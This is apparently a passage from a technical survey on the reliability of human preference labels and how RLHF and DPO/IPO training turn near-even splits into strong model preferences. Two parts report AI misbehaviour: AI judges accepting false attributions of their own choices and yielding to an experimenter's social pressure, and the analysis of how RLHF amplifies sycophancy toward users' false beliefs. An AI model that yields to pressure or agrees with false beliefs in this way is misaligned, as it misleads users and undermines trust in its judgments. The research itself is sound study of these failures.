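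Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 14 students fluent in German and English to compare 400 pairs of machine translations, 100 of them twice. Agreement between a student's first and second judgments, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.51, while agreement between different students was 0.24. The students were inconsistent, but they agreed with themselves much more than with each other, which would not happen if they were choosing at random. Another 16 students scored translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Their self-agreement was lower, at 0.40, but the difference was too small to show that comparisons are more repeatable than scores.

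People can be much more consistent when they judge a property of the texts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that annotators can repeat a judgment of similarity more easily than a judgment of which response is better.

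The same expert can interpret a text differently the second time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed the labels in every myth. The changes followed a pattern, with the two sequences of labels similar but starting one step apart. A study of one expert reading ancient myths is weak evidence about labels for chatbot responses, but it shows that a changed label isn't necessarily random.

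### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets contain no repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. They found 136 cases in which the same person had given near-duplicate items scores at least 15 points apart. The response was the same in only 65 of these. In most of the others, the person had rated two different responses to one prompt and may have had good reason to score them differently. The researchers kept the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were all the same, and sorted them into four categories.

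| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement condemning leaders of insurrections | 63 and 85 |

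The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to the cases the researchers kept, which had a gap of at least 15 points, and not to labels in general. As they acknowledge, the sample therefore cannot show how often people rate the same thing differently. The categories also depend on their judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They could not imagine one for a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Of another 18 cases, which involved opinions, contested values or tasks such as writing a story, they classified 13 as constructed preferences and none as non-attitudes. By the same reasoning, an unstable label on the $20,000 pair would probably count as a constructed preference, because there are good reasons for either choice.

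The second dataset tests sensitivity to wording. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

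Two of these pairs show different kinds of instability. Both prompts in one pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app for security research. Their average ratings were almost identical, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. The individual changes mostly cancelled out, as random error would. The other pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Its averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0. Annotators tended to rate the same prompt higher, so hiring more of them would not have removed the difference. They may also have seen a real distinction, because the prompt with the higher average explicitly mentioned ignoring alarms, and some people could reasonably have thought it more dangerous.

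### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer might drop erratic annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. Details in their appendix suggest smaller effects. The 13 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the latter would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

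The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Verdicts also flip more easily in this dataset than in most, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

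The definition of consistency is a larger problem. The researchers had no exact repeats, so they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Annotators who gave similar ratings to all the privacy prompts counted as consistent. But the prompts ranged from harmless to clearly harmful by design, so a careful annotator who rated one privacy prompt 10 and another 90 could count as inconsistent for noticing the difference.

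It is unclear whether filtering out inconsistent annotators removes noise or people with unusual views. Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Careless answering could produce this pattern, because random ratings average about 50, and careless annotators will look more permissive if careful ones average more than that. But the same pattern would arise if some people sincerely judged each request on its details and considered fewer of them harmful. Removing those people would make the dataset stricter without making it more accurate.

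Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, none of these traits strongly predicted who was inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent annotators probably would not remove one recognisable group. But the traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, so the filter could still remove many permissive annotators while leaving the demographic mix almost unchanged.

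Exact repeats give a fairer filter, because a person with unusual but settled views will pass. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the students with a self-agreement of at least 0.66 in their translation comparisons, agreement between students rose from 0.24 to 0.39, but only five of the 14 students remained. Those five had an average self-agreement of 0.73. Dividing agreement between students by average self-agreement gives a rough estimate of how much they would agree if each were perfectly consistent. This estimate is 0.54 for the five and 0.47 for the full group, so even the students who passed the filter had different ideas of a good translation.

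Collecting repeats is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of five annotators who each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget and gives each annotator 100 repeats, enough to estimate their self-agreement to within about 9 percentage points. The researchers suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which seems too few for deciding whom to drop. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true self-agreement is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. Small numbers of repeats are more useful when developers pool them to estimate how stable a whole dataset is. Developers still need to decide what to do with a pair on which many annotators change their minds, since the annotators may be competent and the two answers close in quality.

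### Choices that people did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were switched. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response that the worker had rejected. Psychologists had used the same trick with photographs of faces, and people missed 87% of the swaps. Wu's participants missed 182 of 200, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

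Some participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that explained the link with Venus, but the next page showed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Wu argues from such cases that annotators construct their preferences during the task and that the labels depend heavily on how the task is set up.

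Failing to notice a swap does not prove that the first choice reflected no real preference. The written reasons are the best evidence of whether it did. Wu used AI models to classify them and then checked the classifications.

| Reason given after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the response shown in its place | 42 | 21.0% |
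| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Among people who missed the swap and gave a specific reason, 69 of 111 described the response they had actually chosen. They seem to have remembered what they liked about it and paid little attention to the text on the new page. People clearly invented reasons in only about a fifth of the swaps. Vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from people who had no real preference or from workers who wanted to finish quickly.

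The design also made swaps easy to miss. The page showed a single response with no A or B label, and participants had little reason to suspect that the website would misreport their choice. A person can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and still fail to recognise it a moment later. In ordinary annotation, the software records the choice when the annotator clicks, and no one swaps it afterwards. The experiment does show that an annotator's explanation is weak evidence that a label reflects a settled preference, since people can explain the opposite choice with equal confidence.

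There is some evidence that a swap can change people's preferences as well as their memory of what they chose. Wu cites earlier experiments in which accepting a swapped face influenced people's later choices, which suggests that believing one has chosen something can make it more attractive. But Wu did not ask participants to judge the pairs again and leaves test-retest stability to future work. A second round of choices would show whether participants returned to their original response and whether the missed swaps were concentrated on close pairs.

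### AI judges and false attributions

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the experimenter, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

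The models could correct the mistake by rereading their own explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without an explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly every error, perhaps by evaluating the responses again. Social pressure had a stronger effect than false information. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but called the other response much better, the typical model agreed 91.4% of the time.

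Models also accepted false attributions more often when their first choice differed from the human label in Anthropic's data. Wu calls these preferences weak and presents the result as a sign that close pairs are the most vulnerable. But a model could confidently disagree with the label, or be undecided and happen to match it. The 50 human participants themselves matched the original labels only 56.1% of the time, so a mismatch is a poor measure of weakness. Better measures would be the probability the model assigned to each choice, or how often it changed its choice when the order of the responses was reversed.

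Asking exactly the same question twice reveals less about an AI judge than about a person. Wu ran the models at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output. A model run this way will usually repeat its choice even when it rates the two responses as almost equal, because it picks the slightly more probable answer every time. Its labels would pass a simple retest, and any slight bias behind them would recur across the whole dataset.

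## What can be learned from labels close to a coin flip

If a developer could ask any number of independent annotators about the $20,000 pair, each label would be like the toss of a coin that may be slightly weighted. Standard statistics gives the number of labels needed to detect the weighting. It also shows that an even split is informative, although a model trained on one label per pair can easily fail to learn that information.

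### Detecting a small preference

Suppose 55% of the population prefers response A. A developer who wants to distinguish this from an even split may find a preference that doesn't exist, or miss one that does. By a common convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of the false finding and aim for an 80% chance of detecting the real preference. If p is the share that prefers A, the number of labels needed is about

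n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

This comes to about 780 labels for a 55% preference, 29 for a 75% preference, and about 4,900 for a 52% preference. The numerator hardly changes with p, so the number of labels is roughly inversely proportional to the squared distance from 50%. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, finding the more popular of two answers to a single question could cost $780 or more when the preference is 55%.

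Random errors raise these numbers. If annotators reverse a share e of their labels at random, the share of labels for A becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

If each label has a probability e of being flipped, the lean towards A is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect the lean is inversely proportional to the square of the lean, so it grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Increase in labels needed | Labels to detect a 55% preference | Labels to detect a 75% preference |
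|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 780 | 29 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1,220 | 47 |
| 30% | 6 times | 4,900 | 194 |
| 40% | 25 times | 19,600 | 780 |
| 45% | 100 times | 78,500 | 3,140 |

The figure of 780 appears twice because 55% of the labels favour A in both cases, whether the preference for A is 75% and 40% of the labels are reversed, or the preference is 55% and there are no errors. More labels would give a more precise estimate of that 55%, but you could not tell from them whether the preference was weak or was clear but obscured by annotators' mistakes.

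Agreement rates give a rough idea of the flip rate. If every pair had a correct answer and all disagreement came from random errors, the 73% agreement in OpenAI's summarisation work would imply a flip rate of about 16%. Developers would then need about 2.2 times as many labels as with error-free annotators, a modest increase. But errors caused only a small share of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and when people are evenly split on a pair, collecting more labels won't identify a preferred answer.

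A wrong guess about a close pair also does little harm if the only aim is to please as many people as possible. A developer who picks B when 55% of people prefer A satisfies 45% of them instead of 55%.

### What an even split reveals

Failing to find a winner is different from learning nothing. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely each observation can pin down an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label's Fisher information about the reward gap is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an evenly split pair, 0.19 when 75% of people prefer A, and 0.05 when 95% do. With n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

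1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

The following table applies this to 100 labels on one pair.

| Labels for A out of 100 | Estimated reward gap | 95% range for the gap | What the labels establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | The gap is small |
| 55 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | The gap is small, but either response could be ahead |
| 95 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.8 | A is clearly ahead, by an uncertain amount |

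When labels split almost evenly between two answers, they are good evidence of how large the gap in preference is, but they don't reliably show which answer people prefer. The size of the gap is harder to estimate when almost everyone chooses the same answer, because the estimate then depends on a handful of dissenting labels, and a few more or fewer would change it a lot.

The same quantity appears in a theoretical analysis of neural reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) derived an upper limit on the error in the reward gap. The limit has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it becomes very loose for one-sided pairs. They conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. This is an argument against discarding contested pairs, since a dataset of clear winners contains little evidence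 about where the gap should be small. The analysis assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features of the text and that training comes close to the best possible fit.

If annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry rule and developers keep collecting labels on a fixed set of responses, the fitted scores converge to the true ones. Thousands of arbitrary labels on the $20,000 pair would therefore give the two responses nearly equal scores. If the labels slightly favored one response, there would be a small gap between the scores, which later training can enlarge.

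### One label per pair

Preference datasets rarely contain repeated comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public chatbot arena, where people compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times and each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N labels.

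Reward models predict scores from features of the text, so labels on similar pairs can substitute for repeated labels on one pair. A dataset might contain 400 differently worded questions about whether to invest a sum at once or in instalments, with one label each and an even split between the two strategies. A reward model that could detect only which strategy an answer recommends couldn't fit all the conflicting labels, and would do best by giving both strategies the same score. But a large language model can also detect incidental details, such as an unusual phrase or a spelling mistake, and use them to memorise all 400 labels.

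The Bradley-Terry loss rewards this memorisation. The table below shows the loss on one recorded label as the gap in favour of the chosen response widens. It also shows the average loss on new labels for the same pair if people are evenly split.

| Reward gap | Loss on the recorded label | Average loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.51 |

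Training can appear to go well while the model's predictions about other annotators get worse. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single label has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. Whichever response it favours, the loss is lowest when the gap between the first and third responses' scores is infinite. If it favours the third, a policy trained on the fitted scores ends up preferring that response, despite the thousand labels on the other pair.

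Stopping training early is a crude defence against overfitting. OpenAI's InstructGPT team found that a reward model's loss on new data could rise after a single pass through the labels. Zhu and colleagues attribute such overfitting to comparisons that occur too rarely in the data. Developers usually train for one pass, which limits memorisation but doesn't identify which labels were toss-ups.

### The case for a fixed margin

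Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that DPO is especially vulnerable to this problem. They describe RLHF and DPO as versions of one objective, in which the policy maximises some function of q, the probability that people prefer its responses to those in the data, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both methods use the log-odds function, log(q / (1 − q)).

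Log-odds have no upper limit, and they give great weight to small changes near certainty. An increase from 98% to 98.7% counts about as much as one from 50% to 60%, and the value at 100% is infinite. In the best policy under this objective, the odds of A against B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the gap is infinite, the penalty has no effect, and the rejected response gets a probability of zero however large β is.

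Small samples of labels are often unanimous, although true preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. With only one label, even an evenly split pair appears to show a 100% preference for whichever response happened to be chosen. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected, because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the gap between its scores finite, so the penalty still has an effect. DPO loses this protection, though developers can still stop training early.

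The researchers' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the preference probability itself instead of its log-odds. Let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. The IPO loss for each label is

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. Suppose the starting model gives two responses, A and B, equal probability, and one label favours A. IPO raises the probability of A to 51% with β = 10, 62% with β = 1, and 99.3% with β = 0.1. DPO, trained until its loss stops falling, would bring it close to 100% in all three cases.

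When several annotators label the same pair, IPO's squared loss averages their labels. If a share p chooses A, the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is zero when they split evenly and a tenth of the full margin when 55% choose A. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that IPO amounts to linear regression for simple models.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each pair. One response beat both others. DPO converged to always choosing that response at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when β was large. These results support the mathematics, but the tests involved no language model, and the researchers left larger tests to future work.

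### Criticisms of IPO

IPO limits how firmly a model can memorise a near coin-flip label, but it uses the same target for every label, whether the annotator was certain or guessing. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this strengthens the training signal on pairs with a small true reward gap and weakens it on pairs with a large one. On DPO's reward scale, the target is a gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. With one label per pair, IPO will therefore tend to overstate a 52% preference and understate a 95% one.

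A developer could raise β to reduce the effect of each label, but then clear labels might have too little effect. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's margin has to be large enough to overcome the starting model's bias. Suppose the starting model is 20 times more likely to give a bad response than a good one. To reverse that order, the margin must exceed log 20, or about 3, which means β must be below about 0.17. With β that low, one arbitrary label on the $20,000 pair would also multiply the odds of the chosen response by more than 20.

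IPO's loss also doesn't fully enforce the penalty it is meant to enforce. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that both IPO and DPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. If the starting model gives A and B a 30% probability each, training could cut both to 3% without changing the loss, and the remaining 94% would go to responses that no annotator had compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the data cover every response the starting model could give. They acknowledge that without this assumption there can be infinitely many solutions.

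Language models can produce far too many responses for any dataset to cover. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods trained only on a fixed dataset, including DPO and IPO, need full coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy. RLHF needs less because it samples responses from the policy during training and can measure directly how far the policy has moved. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), who include several of IPO's inventors, accept that training on fixed data can produce a bad policy with a low loss. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, they propose a version of IPO that collects new labels on the current policy's responses. New responses would improve coverage, but a single label on a close pair would still be just as arbitrary.

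### Guarantees for training with random errors

The infinite gaps in these arguments arise only if training continues until the loss can fall no further. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed models after a limited number of training steps, as is usual in practice. For DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, they give conditions under which a model trained with some labels reversed still ranks new pairs correctly.

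The proof assumes simplified data. Prompts fall into two groups, and the correct choice in one group is the wrong choice in the other. The model's internal representations of the prompts cluster around one direction for each group. Annotators reverse labels independently at a fixed rate e. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero until e nears 50%, and e can get closer to 50% as the dataset grows. If the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for a single pair. When e is 50%, the model is right half the time.

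Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. Each set contained statements that fit a trait and statements that didn't. The trait was a desire to remove safety precautions in one set and a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are bargains between parties that cannot communicate, in the other. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement were more than three times as far apart in the acausal trade set. As the theory predicts, accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate in that set than in the safety set.

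These results are reassuring about mistakes on clear pairs, but they offer little evidence about close ones. The main theorem assumes that every prompt has a correct choice. Im and Li also studied a version in which annotators are less consistent when the true gap is small, and found similar results. But they still measured success by whether the model ranks the better response higher. This measure ignores the size of the gap, so a model that strongly favored one of two equally good responses would score no worse than one that barely favored it.

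### When missing context creates an even split

An even split can also come from pooling two groups with opposite views. For the $20,000 question, suppose 90% of people with secure savings prefer response A, and 10% of people without savings do. If half of the labels come from each group and the dataset doesn't record the labeler's group, the data will show only the pooled preference of 50%.

The Bradley-Terry model then fits a gap of zero, although the correct gap is about 2.2 in favour of A for people with savings and about 2.2 in favour of B for the other group. A model given information about the asker's savings could choose the response that 90% of similar people prefer, whereas without it the model can satisfy only half of all askers on average. If 60% of the labels came from people with savings, the pooled preference for A would be 58%, and training would favour A for everyone.

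Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what standard training does with such data. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input, including the annotator's identity, the labelling instructions and passing moods. They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

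The proof uses the fact that, leaving aside regularisation, the best-fitting scores must predict the right total number of wins for each response, even if they get individual pairs wrong. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as the actual totals. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model free to give each response any score, conditions that real training meets only roughly.

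The response with the highest Borda count may not be the one the majority prefers. Suppose a third response, C, advises keeping the $20,000 in a savings account. Suppose also that 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invest at once | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
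| B: instalments | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C: savings account | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other responses with 60% of the vote, but B has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%. Collecting more labels would not correct this error, because a single score per response can't represent both groups' rankings.

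It is debatable whether B is the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. A stronger objection is that the ranking of A and B depends on which other responses happened to be in the data. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won. Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the scores would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A, their favourite, would win.

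Replacing DPO with IPO doesn't avoid the problem. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) shows that, when all pairs are equally likely to be compared, IPO's loss has the same solutions as a loss built directly on the Borda count. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that however responses are sampled, if the method is fixed in advance, IPO will fail to put the majority's choice first for some preferences. By their formula, IPO would favour A in the savings example only if C made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. They also proved that whenever the majority has a choice, some way of sampling makes IPO put it first, but finding that way requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

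Missing context is less harmful when it acts like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if it changes each response's value by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. This condition fits annotators who misjudge each response at random, but not the savings example, where the same missing fact makes one response better and the other worse.

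Comparisons also don't show how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose B is worth 3 units more than A to half of the askers and 1 unit less to the other half. On average, B is better by 1 unit. If B were instead worth 1 unit more to the first half and 3 units less to the second, it would be worse by 1 unit on average. The labels would split 50 to 50 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone when context is missing, even with unlimited labels.

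The researchers looked for such effects in Anthropic's data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of label has no information about which criterion each annotator used. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
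|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs, nearly seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. This fits the theorem, although many other ways of averaging the two sets would also give an intermediate result. The missing fact was also unusually easy to supply, because Anthropic had stored the two kinds of label separately.

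## How training enlarges a slight tilt in the labels

If 55% of annotators prefer response A, which recommends investing the $20,000 at once, over response B, a correctly fitted reward model scores A only 0.2 higher. This small gap accurately reflects the nearly even split. But the next stage of training rewards the policy for high scores, so the policy can end up giving almost everyone A's recommendation.

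### From a small gap to a strong preference

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty gives each response a probability

π(response) ∝ π_start(response) × exp(reward / β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

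Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A and B, and the reward gap is 0.2. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by e^0.2, or 1.22, so the policy gives A 55% of the time, the same rate at which annotators chose it. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^2, or about 7.4, and the policy gives A 88% of the time. The table shows how often the policy would give A for other splits in the annotators' choices, assuming the same starting model.

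| Labels for A | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An even split in the labels stays even, but a slight lean grows quickly as β falls. A consistent tie-breaker can easily produce such a lean. If nine annotators in ten have no preference and toss a coin, while the tenth always picks the longer response, the longer response wins 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the policy would then choose the longer response 88% of the time. Random errors reduce the lean. If annotators also reversed 10% of their labels at random, the longer response would win 54% of the time, and the policy would choose it 83% of the time.

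These figures describe the policy that training aims for, and real training may stop well short of it. The value of β also means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the researchers who first used RLHF on language models set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. They raised β when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy had not moved far enough. If most training pairs were close, the small reward gaps would move the policy little at first, and this method would lower β until the policy moved further.

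### Preference collapse

The starting model usually favours one response. If it gives A 20% of the time, training on the 55:45 labels raises this to only 23% at β = 1, but to 65% at β = 0.1. The two responses are equally likely when β is about 0.145. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derived the general formula for this crossover in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Lowering β shifts the trained model away from what the starting model tended to write and towards what the reward model scores highest.

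Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that RLHF is biased even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Their goal is "preference matching", in which a 55:45 split among people produces a 55:45 split in the policy's responses. Without a penalty, a policy that maximises reward would always give the response that 51% of people prefer. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the policy matches people's preferences only if the starting model gives both responses the same probability. If the starting model gives one response 99% of the time, the policy will also give it about 99% of the time, even if the labels lean modestly towards the other. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority's preference. They show that replacing the KL divergence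 with related measures does not remove the bias.

To see whether starting models are this lopsided, the researchers generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one response was far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or parts of words) and shrinks as the text gets longer. This makes the result hard to apply to advice, because a model can recommend instalments in many different wordings, and a large difference in probability between two exact texts doesn't mean that the model nearly always makes the same recommendation.

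Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The policy then maximises the average of

reward(response) − log π(response).

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The best policy now gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), whatever the starting model favoured, so a 55:45 preference produces a 55:45 split. The researchers proved that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, this is the only bonus that makes the policy's split match the preference.

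In practice, the full bonus made OPT-1.3B stop writing natural sentences. Most possible strings of text are meaningless, and a reward model learns little about them in training, so the researchers applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. They then measured the distance between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. Compared with standard RLHF, the distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But Llama's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the method may have replaced one bias with another.

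Matching is also a debatable goal, even for questions with no single correct answer, the only ones to which Xiao and colleagues apply it. If askers have the same preferences as annotators, a policy that always recommends A satisfies 55% of them. A policy that recommends A to a random 55% and B to the rest satisfies only 50.5%, because it often gives people an answer they don't prefer. Matching preserves the minority's answer, which is useful if people consult the model to learn the range of opinion, but it doesn't direct each answer to the people who prefer it.

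### When training increases agreement with the user

A tilt in the labels can also make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief and work out when RLHF increases it. They begin with a fixed reward model. Among the starting model's responses to a prompt, let M_agree be the average of exp(reward / β) for those that agree with the user, and M_correct the average for those that correct the user. The best policy multiplies the odds of agreement by

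M_agree / M_correct.

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when M_agree is larger. It has little effect if the starting model almost never agrees, because multiplying tiny odds usually leaves them small. The same formula works for any feature a response either has or lacks, such as recommending instalments.

When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and whether it increases agreement with the user depends on the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues trace these averages to the labels on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing response in a mixed pair. If the average of log(p / (1 − p)) over all mixed pairs is positive, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score, and weak training increases agreement.

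This average can have the opposite sign from the log-odds of most pairs. Suppose annotators compare ten agreeing responses with one correction. They prefer nine of the ten to the correction by 55 to 45, but they reject the tenth by 95 to 5 because it is incoherent. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.1. The average predicts the direction of change only when training is weak (large β). If the starting model agrees half the time and is equally likely to give each of the ten, training with β = 5 reduces agreement slightly, to 49.8%. Training with β = 0.1 almost eliminates the incoherent response and strongly favours the other nine, so agreement rises to 87%.

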